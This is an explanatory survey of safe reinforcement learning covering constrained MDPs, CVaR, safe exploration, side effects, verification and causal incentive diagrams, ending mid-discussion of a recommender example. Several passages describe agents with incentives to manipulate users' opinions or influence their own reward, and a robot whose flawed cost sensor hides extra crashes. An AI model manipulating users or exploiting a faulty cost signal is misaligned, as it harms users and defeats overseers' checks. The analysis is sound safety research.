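maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

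García and Fernández use the term more widely. Their examples include constraints that keep the expected return above a minimum or the variance of the return below a maximum. The constraints need not concern physical harm. For example, New York State's tax department used a constrained learner to plan tax collection, with limits set by the law and by available staff.

Suppose the robot's designer allows a crash probability of at most 0.02. The fast route alone breaks the limit and the slow route alone wastes some of it, so the best policy is a mixture. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its crash probability is

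0.05p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.04p

which reaches 0.02 at p = 0.25. The expected reward is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. The robot should take the fast route a quarter of the time.

Algorithms usually find such policies by the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price. Write J(π) for the expected discounted reward and C(π) for the expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

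and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary MDP, with the reward at each step reduced by λ times the cost, and any standard learning algorithm can work on it. What remains is to find the right price.

In the example, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05λ and the slow route 6 − 0.01λ. They are equal at λ = 100, where each is worth 5. This value of λ is also the rate at which average reward rises as the limit on crash probability is relaxed. If the designer raised the limit from 0.02 to 0.03, the robot could take the fast route half the time, which would increase its average reward by one unit, to 8.

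A designer could instead have set a penalty of 100 per crash from the start, but would have had to know that number. With a penalty of 99, the robot always takes the fast route and crashes two and a half times as often as the limit permits. With a penalty of 101, it always takes the slow route and earns 6 instead of 7. The main practical argument for constraints is that a limit on crashes is easier to choose and defend than a penalty.

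The right λ minimizes the agent's best achievable L. In the example, that best value is 8.5 at λ = 50, 7 at λ = 100, and 7.5 at λ = 150. The minimum, 7, equals the reward of the best permitted mixture. This equality is an instance of the general result in the title of a NeurIPS paper, *Constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap*, which *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) cites.

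In practice the algorithm adjusts λ as the agent learns:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(C(π) − d) }

The multiplier λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays inside, and η sets how fast λ changes. With η = 1,000 and λ = 0 at the start, the robot takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 0.03, so λ rises by 30. After four such rounds, λ is 120 and the robot switches to the slow route. It is now 0.01 inside the limit, so λ falls by 10 a round. After three rounds on the slow route (assuming the robot stays on it at λ = 100, where the two routes are equally good), λ is 90, the robot returns to the fast route, and the cycle repeats. In this cycle, the robot takes the fast route in one round out of four, which is the right mixture.

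But no single round produces the right policy. An engineer who stopped training and installed the latest version would get a robot that always takes the fast route or always takes the slow one. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) is one of several recent papers on guarantees for the final policy rather than the average over training.

The constraint limits only an average, so it does not rule out a crash on the first trip. García and Fernández list the failure to prevent fatal outcomes in the short term as a drawback of constrained methods. Discounting also gives late crashes little weight. With γ = 0.9, a crash at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted cost, so a policy that was certain to crash then would satisfy a limit of 0.02.

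### The probability of an error as a cost

Geibel and Wysotzki avoided the second problem by leaving the cost undiscounted. They started from a set Φ of error states, such as a tank level outside its permitted range, and defined the risk of a policy π from a state x as

ρ(x) = P(the agent ever enters Φ, starting from x and following π)

Geibel had proposed this measure in 2001, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. In the JAIR paper, he and Wysotzki gave a short proof that the risk is also an expected cost. The agent incurs a single cost of 1 if a run ends in an error state, and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of ending in an error state. Keeping the chance of an explosion below ω therefore becomes a constrained MDP problem.

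They had two reasons for not simply giving explosions a large negative reward. First, a plant's operator would not learn from that reward how likely an explosion was. Second, the return in a chemical plant corresponds to its yield, and they thought it inappropriate to combine yield with the harm from an accident that might kill people.

Their algorithm nevertheless combines the two internally. It looks for the policy that maximises

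ξV(x) − ρ(x)

where V is the ordinary expected return and ξ is a weight, in effect the reciprocal of λ. It begins with ξ = 0, so the agent first learns the least risky policy it can find, which also reveals whether the limit is achievable. Then it increases ξ step by step until the risk exceeds the limit ω. This explains why García and Fernández file the paper under weighted sums of return and risk, although the problem it solves is a constrained one.

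On the two delivery routes, the algorithm would keep to the slow route until ξ passed 0.01, then switch to the fast route. This would raise the risk to 0.05, so the algorithm would return to the slow route, for a reward of 6. It would miss the mixture worth 7 because Geibel and Wysotzki, who wanted an efficient algorithm and a predictable agent, considered only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. They may have given up more reward than necessary. They cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, for a fixed starting state, one constraint and equal discount factors, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

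The convergence proof covers only a fixed ξ, a finite number of states, and the same discount factor for reward and risk. If the reward is discounted and the risk is not, the authors conjecture that the algorithm converges when the agent can never revisit a state, and warn that it may oscillate otherwise. Discounting the risk too prevents the oscillation but underestimates the risk.

They first tested the algorithm on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where each move had a 21% chance of going in the wrong direction. The limit on risk was 0.13. The policy that maximised reward exceeded this limit when it started from two of the 25 ordinary squares, while the algorithm found a policy that stayed within the limit from all 25. Reducing risk could lower the reward only slightly, since even the least risky policy had an average value of 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the most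 rewarding one.

In the harder tank test, the controller had to keep the outflow near 0.8 and the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75 over 16 time steps, while the inflow varied at random. Li and colleagues had already solved a version of the problem with mathematical programming, assuming the inflow was normally distributed. With a 10% chance of violation allowed, the squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.02 for the learned controller and 0.0484 for Li and colleagues' solution. With 20% allowed, it was 0.0076 and 0.0123, respectively.

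That comparison favors the learner, which could see the tank level and react to it, whereas Li's solution was a schedule fixed in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki trained a controller without access to the tank level, it did slightly better than Li's at 20% (0.0104) and worse at 10% (0.0622). The main advantage of learning is that it works without assuming a normal distribution. Geibel and Wysotzki showed this on a version of the task that also limited the concentrations of two substances, but the lowest risk they could reach there was 0.062, meaning violations in about 6% of runs.

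All of this took place in simulation, where an overflowing tank does no damage. García and Fernández point out that an agent learns this kind of risk only by entering error states repeatedly, which would be unacceptable in a real plant.

### Conditional value at risk

A limit on expected cost treats a certain loss of 5 and a 5% chance of losing 100 as equally bad. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging the loss over only the worst outcomes, which at a 95% confidence level are the worst 5% of cases.

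Suppose a crash is a loss of 100 and a trip without a crash is a loss of 0. On the fast route the robot crashes in 5% of trips, so the worst 5% of trips are all crashes and the CVaR is 100. On the slow route it crashes in 1% of trips, so the worst 5% consist of that 1% and 4% in which nothing goes wrong, and the CVaR is their average loss, (1 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 20. The expected loss is 5 on the fast route and 1 on the slow route.

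On these two routes CVaR only multiplies the expected loss by 20, so it would not change which route looks safer. CVaR matters when losses vary in size. A third route with a certain loss of 5, say from scratched paint, has the same expected loss as the fast route but a CVaR of 5 instead of 100. CVaR can also miss differences in risk. The fast route's CVaR would still be 100 if its crash probability rose from 5% to 10%, because the worst 5% of trips would still all be crashes.

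An older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the smallest loss that the agent stays at or below with at least 95% probability. It is 0 on both routes because at least 95% of trips on each end without a crash. Limiting VaR amounts to limiting the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, which engineers call a chance constraint. Such a constraint ignores how far the loss exceeds the threshold.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for both kinds of limit. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the agent minimises its expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second, "constraint" cost below a tolerance. Their starting point is a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

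CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Z is the loss, α is the confidence level (0.95 above), and ν is a trial threshold. The expectation includes only the part of each loss above ν, and the best ν is the VaR. On the slow route the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, as before.

The formula lets the algorithm learn ν as one more number instead of sorting outcomes to find the worst ones. In each round of the simplest version, the agent completes a batch of runs under its current policy, and the algorithm uses them to estimate the slopes of the Lagrangian with respect to ν, the policy parameters and the multiplier λ. It then adjusts ν and the policy to lower the Lagrangian, and λ to raise it. The step sizes make ν change fastest and λ slowest, so ν has nearly settled before the policy changes much, and the policy has nearly settled before λ does.

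A second family of algorithms, actor-critic, learns estimates of future cost and uses them to update the policy after every step. These algorithms include the running total of the constraint cost in the agent's description of its state. An agent with a limit on bad outcomes needs this information because it should behave differently once it has used most of its allowance.

Chow and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. The proofs assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. The proofs for the actor-critic versions with a CVaR limit also assume a special way of sampling states. Chow and colleagues leave the natural case, in which the agent follows its policy, to future work.

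Their first experiment was a purchasing problem. A buyer has 20 steps to accept a price that doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35 at each step, and pays a small charge for waiting. The average of the worst 5% of costs had to be at most 3. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated runs of each finished policy.

| Algorithm | Limit on | Average cost | Average of worst 5% |
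|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | nothing | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | nothing | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | probability of a cost of 3 or more | 1.82 | 4.01 |

Both CVaR algorithms stayed within the limit, but the policy-gradient version reduced the worst cases to 2 when 3 would have been enough, and its average cost was 70% higher than the unconstrained version's. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and note that other experiments in the literature had the same problem. The actor-critic version's average cost was only about a fifth higher.

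The last row shows that a policy can satisfy a chance constraint and still have worse bad runs than an agent with no limit. Fewer than 5% of this policy's runs had a cost of 3 or more, which met the constraint, but its worst 5% of runs had a higher average cost than the worst 5% for the agent with no limit.

The second experiment, on choosing advertisements for visitors to a company's website, is harder to interpret. The return was each visitor's discounted number of clicks over 15 steps. The authors report that the constrained actor-critic algorithm raised the average in the tail from 0 to 0.137, while the overall average fell from 0.581 to 0.253. But 0.137 cannot be the average for the worst 5% of visitors. A single click adds at least 0.75 to a visitor's return, so an overall average of 0.253 means that about two-thirds of visitors or more never clicked, and the worst 5% must average 0.

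The numbers do make sense as averages over everyone except the best 5%. The likely cause is inconsistent notation. The paper's text describes CVaR as the average of the worst α share of losses, but its formula averages the worst 1 − α share, and α is 0.05 here and 0.95 in the purchasing problem. If so, the constraint made the system win clicks from more of the ordinary visitors instead of a few enthusiasts, which has little to do with rare disasters.

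### OmniSafe and current work

By the 2020s the field had many algorithms but no well-maintained common software. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI released a package with four algorithms in 2019 and never updated it. They describe a replacement, built at Peking University, that covers agents that learn by acting, from recorded data, or by first learning a model of their surroundings. Researchers can use it to train, display and evaluate a Lagrangian agent in a few lines of code.

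The library separates the learning algorithm from the code that connects it to a simulator, so a researcher can change one without rewriting the other. It can also convert one kind of problem into another. Replacing a single component turns an ordinary constrained MDP into a version with a safety variable in the state, much as Chow and colleagues added the running cost to the state. The developers checked their algorithms against the results in the original papers on two sets of simulated tasks. Such checks matter because a small difference in implementation can be mistaken for progress. The article does not claim any new result about safety.

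Much of the recent work has appeared at conferences. Satisfying a known constraint is still difficult. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026) identify two reasons why agents that reuse old experience violate their constraints: they explore without regard to cost, and they systematically underestimate future cost. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) make the policy safer gradually instead of forcing it to satisfy the constraint at each update.

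### Who writes the cost function

The main objection to this line of work is that it takes the cost function as given. Geibel and Wysotzki start from a predefined set of error states. Chow and colleagues include the constraint cost in their definition of the problem. In OmniSafe, the simulator supplies a cost at every step, alongside the reward. Alignment researchers consider defining harm the unsolved part, and none of these methods attempts it. Ji and colleagues say that safe reinforcement learning aims to "align RL agents with harmless intentions", but OmniSafe aligns an agent only with the cost the simulator supplies.

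A mistake in the cost function can also disable the constraint without anyone noticing. Suppose the delivery robot's impact sensor registers every crash on the slow route but only one in five on the fast route, where the robot mostly hits people and other soft things. Both routes then have a recorded crash rate of 0.01, although the true rate on the fast route is 0.05. The robot takes the fast route every time, and the multiplier drops to zero because the recorded rate is below the limit. The log shows a reward of 10 with half the permitted number of crashes. A better optimiser would only find the fast route sooner.

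Defenders of constraints can answer that some safety limits are easy to specify. For example, a tank level is either inside its range or not. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites work on planning radiotherapy for prostate cancer, where limits on the dose are part of the problem. In such cases a constraint removes a source of error, because the designer no longer has to choose a penalty for accidents. This argument holds for machines with a narrow job and few ways to fail. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because its designers could not list every harm in advance.

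Another reply is that the agent could learn the cost. *Learning safety constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards*, which *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) cites, takes this approach. It helps that in a constrained MDP, if several people each keep the expected cost within the limit, an agent that picks one of them at random and copies that person for the whole run also stays within it, even if nobody has written the cost down.

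But the guarantee holds only if the people the agent copies were safe, and it covers only mixtures of what they did. A system more capable than its teachers will have options that none of them tried, and their demonstrations cannot show whether those options are safe.

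## Safe exploration and unintended side effects

Designers often cannot describe in advance the harm that a constraint should prevent. An engineer may know what a helicopter crash is without knowing which control movements cause one. Another may forget that there is a rug on the robot's floor. In both cases, the agent has to avoid harm that its model of the world does not yet include. JAIR has published methods for each case.

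### Exploring close to a safe baseline

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) used the helicopter as one of their test cases. They treated unfamiliar states as dangerous so that their agent, unlike Geibel and Wysotzki's, would seldom have to enter error states. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), changes how the agent explores but not its objective. It starts from an existing baseline controller that performs the task safely but poorly.

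The agent first learns to copy the baseline. It keeps a memory of cases, each containing a state, an action and an estimate of the return that follows. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored case by Euclidean distance. If that distance is within a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and action as a new case. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

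PI-SRL works better than recording everything the baseline does. In the helicopter task, recording 100 runs filled the memory with 600,000 cases, and the resulting copy still crashed continually because small errors took it into states the baseline had never visited. In PI-SRL, the baseline takes over in those states and shows the agent what to do, so the agent needed fewer than 50,000 cases to fly without crashing.

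The agent then tries to improve on its copy:

1. It runs the copied policy several times to estimate the value V of each stored state.
2. In a known state, it adds a small random change to the stored action. The change comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter.
3. In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back among known states.
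4. After each run, the agent ignores what happened unless the total reward was within 5% of the best run so far.
5. After a good run, it computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each known state s, where r is the reward it received and s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that the changed action did better than expected, so the agent stores it in place of the old one. It also stores the unknown states it passed through, which become known.

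The known region therefore moves as the agent learns. In a car-parking task, the baseline took the long path around an obstacle. After 200 trials, the agent had found a shorter path on the other side and deleted the long one from its memory.

### What the risk parameter buys

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulations: parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter in wind, and running a company against five programmed competitors. In the parking task, σ = 0.0009 produced no collisions but hardly improved on the baseline. Total reward was highest at σ = 0.09, averaging about 6.1 per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline. At that setting the car hit something in an average of 78.8 of 500 trials, or nearly one in six. Raising σ to 0.9 led to more collisions and less reward.

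The helicopter results are more impressive. The reward there is a penalty for straying from a target position, and the baseline averaged a penalty of about 78,000 per run. With σ = 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged less than half that, about 36,000 over 5,000 runs, and never crashed, though García and Fernández call the performance at this setting weak. With σ = 0.009, the penalty fell to about 15,000, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. The program that had won a 2009 competition on the same task had a slightly lower penalty, about 14,300, but crashed far more often.

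The company simulation shows why defining risk by unfamiliarity can help. García and Fernández also ran an adapted version of Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm there, but the simulated company went bankrupt too rarely for the algorithm to learn what leads to bankruptcy. PI-SRL did not need bankruptcies to learn from, and there were none in its runs at any setting up to σ = 9.

No single value of σ is safe for every task. PI-SRL earned its best reward at σ = 0.09 in the parking task, 0.00009 in the pole task, 0.009 in the helicopter task and 90 in the company task. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too great, which means that the designer finds the limit by having accidents.

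The method also assumes that nearby states call for similar actions. Its threshold θ is the average distance between successive states when the baseline is in control. Suppose a delivery robot moves 40 cm at a time, so θ is 40 cm, and has often stood 20 cm from the top of a staircase. A point 15 cm beyond the edge is only 35 cm from that spot, so the algorithm would treat it as known. García and Fernández warn that a badly chosen θ can cause this kind of mistake.

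Staying in familiar states does not protect the agent if the environment changes. Tripling the random noise in the car's steering made it collide continually under the copied policy, even with σ at zero and the baseline ready to take over in unknown states. An agent could ask a person for help instead of relying on an automatic baseline, and learning theorists have proved guarantees for some agents that do this.

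### Harm that nobody wrote down

A baseline can avoid crashes and still do damage that its designer overlooked. PI-SRL would copy that damage, since every state on the baseline's usual route counts as known. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The shortest route crosses a rug, and the box dirties the rug. The reward function doesn't penalize this because the designer never thought about the rug.

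Negative side effects are undesirable, unmodelled effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. For example, a robot can dirty a rug without violating any constraint, because nobody specified one that covers rugs.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines side effects more widely, as any real-world changes that a plan causes but its goal did not explicitly prescribe. This avoids having to specify which changes are bad, but it also includes harmless and welcome changes, so an agent that minimised side effects in this sense might avoid beneficial ones too. Saisubramanian and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that penalises an agent for moving the world away from a baseline state.

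### Learning a penalty from feedback

Their own first method leaves the original reward unchanged and adds a second objective. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again. The main task has priority, but the agent may give up a limited amount of reward on it to reduce the predicted penalty. That limit is called the slack, δ (not the δ in PI-SRL).

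Their algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all harm by solving the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, then taking the difference in expected reward. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the shortest route that avoids the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 steps, ignoring discounting. If the rug covers the whole floor, no harmless route exists, so the algorithm returns an infinite slack and the user has to choose a limit.

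As written, the slack rule may forbid the detours that the slack is meant to allow. To keep the total loss within δ, the planner lets each choice lose at most (1 − γ)δ, which is a twentieth of the slack at γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments. But a robot that goes round a rug may lose all three steps at a single fork, which would exceed that limit. The method did reduce harm in the experiments, so the program presumably applied the allowance more loosely than the formula specifies.

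The experiments used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, pushing the box carried a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another, and none on the rest. In the second, a car that drove fast through a puddle splashed water, which carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. Driving slowly avoided the splash but doubled the cost of the move. The table compares the kinds of feedback when a harmless route existed.

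| Feedback | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction in harm with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action in a random sample | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely harmful actions | Less effective, because the agent never learns about mild harm |
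| Corrections | A person watches, stops the agent and names a better action | Efficient, needing few samples, but requires constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | The agent treats its departures from a person's example as harmful | Unreliable, even with more examples |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions in a simulator that reports penalties | Effective after a reasonable number of runs |

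Avoiding the harm required little slack in these tasks, typically within 15% of the main task's cost. As Saisubramanian and colleagues raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed value, the average penalty tended to fall and the main task's cost changed little.

The learning problem was easy, though. In the box task, the model had to consider only whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three kinds of surface it was on. When the researchers removed the surface from the robot's state description, the robot could no longer reliably learn where the harm occurred. So the method helps if a designer leaves the rug out of the reward but happens to include it in the state description, and helps much less if the rug is missing from both. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a repository of observed incidents, exists partly to give researchers test cases beyond such simple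 grids.

The method is also suitable only for minor harms, because it ranks the agent's task above avoiding side effects. An agent making a delivery will dirty a rug if the detour around it is too long, which most owners would accept, but by the same rule it would injure someone if avoiding the injury required too long a detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore exclude safety-critical side effects, and suggest that these may require a different order of priorities.

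### Changing the room instead of the robot

Sometimes it is easier to move the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, proposed that a person make small changes to the surroundings while the robot continues to optimise its task, and the 2022 JAIR paper develops the idea. The robot supplies sample trips under its current policy. The person estimates the harm and picks the change with the largest value of

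reduction in penalty − cost of the change

The robot then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it has not reduced the harm or if the robot can no longer do its job within the slack.

In the box task, the researchers offered 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. Software stood in for the person and, after seeing at most five trips, found a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's route. In a driving task with potholes, the software needed ten trips to eliminate the harm when it could consider every change. When limited to four changes, it only reduced the harm.

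This approach works even if the robot cannot perceive the rug, and it can remove harm that the robot could not avoid by any route. However, the person must be able to alter the surroundings, and a permanent change may interfere with other robots or later tasks.

### Verification after learning

An agent that keeps learning can lose a safety property it once had. PI-SRL stores a new action after a single good run, without checking what else the action might do. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (JAIR, 2000) had earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which agents' plans are formally verified before release and again after every change made by learning. If a check fails, the agent repairs the plan or chooses a different change.

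The title of Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) refers to Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had asked AI researchers how to formalise "harm" and how an agent could avoid it with a manageable amount of computation. Gordon thought the law too general to implement directly, so she replaced it with specific properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

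Each plan in Gordon's system is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach, and either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample. Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The properties to check include that a rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and that whenever the far rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives a delivery.

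Checking is slow because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, but a rover may have to adapt quickly. Gordon proved that some changes cannot break certain kinds of property and so need no new check. Suppose the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. The new plan allows only action sequences that the old one allowed, so a property that held for every old sequence still holds. For riskier changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could affect. In her tests, one was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

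Gordon saw early that learning can introduce side effects, and her system is stricter about them than PI-SRL. But its guarantee applies only to the plan, and only to properties that someone has thought to specify. Model checking can prove that the rover never delivers during a transmission, but it cannot reveal that deliveries shake the lander's antenna loose. Her method also needs a plan with few enough states to search, which a large neural network does not provide.

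### Damage that builds up slowly

Suppose the delivery robot's shortest route crosses a lawn. One crossing leaves no mark, but a hundred in a month kill the grass.

PI-SRL would not react to repeated crossings of the lawn, because every position on it soon becomes a known state and the hundredth crossing looks the same as the first. Adding a count of crossings to the state would not help much. Whenever the count moved beyond the threshold, the baseline would take over, nothing bad would happen, and after a good run the agent would store the new count as known.

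The feedback method fails too, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, because it must attach every penalty to a single action in a single state. A person who judged the crossings one at a time would approve the first 99 and might penalize only the hundredth, by which time the grass would be dead. If that penalty were 10, the agent would have conflicting labels for the same action, and its model would predict a penalty of about 0.1 per crossing. The agent would avoid the lawn entirely if the slack allowed it and otherwise keep crossing. It could not learn to cross only occasionally.

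Later work on side effects has not removed this limit. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses the most informative kind of feedback to ask for, but it still defines side effects as immediate. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses harm that several agents cause together. It estimates a penalty for their joint behaviour and divides it among them according to blame. This could help if a hundred robots each crossed the lawn once and someone had already estimated the joint harm, but it does not address one robot crossing repeatedly.

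A model checker would catch the problem with certainty if somebody had specified the limit. Gordon allows properties to be written as automata, and an automaton with a state for each number of crossings could detect any plan that permits a hundredth crossing. But the harm would then be an ordinary constraint, and somebody would already have done the difficult part, which is realising that crossings add up.

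Environment shaping is the best candidate when nobody has written a limit. The person judges the robot's whole policy, so the penalty can apply to a sequence of actions, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the method can handle harm caused this way. Someone who watched a few trips and knew that the robot would make them every day could lay stepping stones before the lawn was damaged. The experiments did not test this, because each rug, vase and car was damaged by a single action. The person would also need to know that repeated trips damage a lawn, because the sample trips would all look harmless.

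## Formal definitions of agents and their incentives

The methods described so far learn about harm from accidents, people's feedback or a written rule. Another approach is to predict, from a system's design, which parts of the world it will have a reason to change. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph that shows an agent's decisions as squares, its goals (or "utilities") as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dashed arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

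In a diagram with one agent and one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. Suppose a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. The content it recommends affects the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might, for example, nudge users towards extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict.

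Marking the wrong decision-maker in a diagram leads to wrong predictions about incentives. *Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning system made of an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward, and the critic's goal is for its estimates to match that reward. If someone treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its goal in the resulting diagram. The diagram therefore wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or its own reward, even though the actor picks actions for the reward they should bring.

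Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the reliability of incentive diagrams in 2019 because this faulty diagram looked reasonable. Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, responded in an August 2022 preprint, which AIJ published in 2023. They propose an experimental test to determine which parts of a system are agents.

### A system that would adapt

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

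The rock is a problem for definitions based only on what a system actually does. Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming that it pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this could count the rock as an agent. The 2018 definition also fails for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because that behaviour is already too short to compress. The definition from Kenton and colleagues avoids both problems by comparing what the system does in one world with what it would do in another.

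### From experiments to a diagram

The formal version starts from a structural causal model, which computes every variable from its direct causes and some random noise:

V = f(direct causes of V, noise)

An intervention replaces one of these equations with another, for instance by fixing V at a chosen value. An arrow runs from W to V if changing W while holding every other variable fixed changes V.

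The paper's smallest example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Going right is worth

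pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and going left is worth 0.3. The difference between the two is always (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the mouse should go right when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left when only one of them is above.

The graph D → X → U does not show that an agent is present, since three falling dominoes would produce the same graph. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

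Changing a variable is different from changing its mechanism. An experimenter who picks up the mouse and puts it on the left changes X once, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters the ice or the cheese for many trials and waits until the mouse's behaviour settles. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, going right is worth only 0.3 and the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. If p falls to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9, the mouse also learns to go left, so there is an arrow from the ice mechanism too.

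These two arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not what it wants. It cares about the ice only because its position decides whether it eats. To separate goals from means, the paper calls an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
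2. V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

The first test shows that W matters for its own sake, and the second that V adapts for the sake of its effects.

The cheese arrow passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the first test has nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. In the second test, the experimenter can put the mouse on a random side regardless of its choice. Both choices then have the same value, so the mouse has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. The ice arrow fails the first test because, if the mouse receives cheese half the time wherever it stands, it has no reason to adapt to the ice.

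A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. Removing the mechanisms leaves a causal influence diagram in which the mouse's position lies on the path from its decision to the cheese, so the mouse has an incentive to control its position.

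The experimenter has to change the mechanisms enough to alter the mouse's best action. In his AI Alignment Forum post announcing the paper, *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton describes the mouse as adapting if it knows that the ice has become more slippery. But if p fell only from 0.75 to 0.6, going right would still be best and the mouse would not change its behaviour. An experimenter who kept both p and q between 0.6 and 0.9 would find no arrows between mechanisms and conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

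### What the mechanisms reveal

The procedure finds two decisions with different utilities in the actor-critic системe, and therefore two agents. This rules out the faulty diagram but does not yet give the right prediction, because the rule about paths applies only to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say the rule would need to be extended to several agents to capture the combined influence of an actor and critic. They do get the expected answer, that the system has an incentive to influence both the state and the reward, from a coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent. But a modeller would need to know that this level of detail was appropriate.

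The mechanisms also reveal a mistake that can occur even when the labels are correct. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a user model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram had no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

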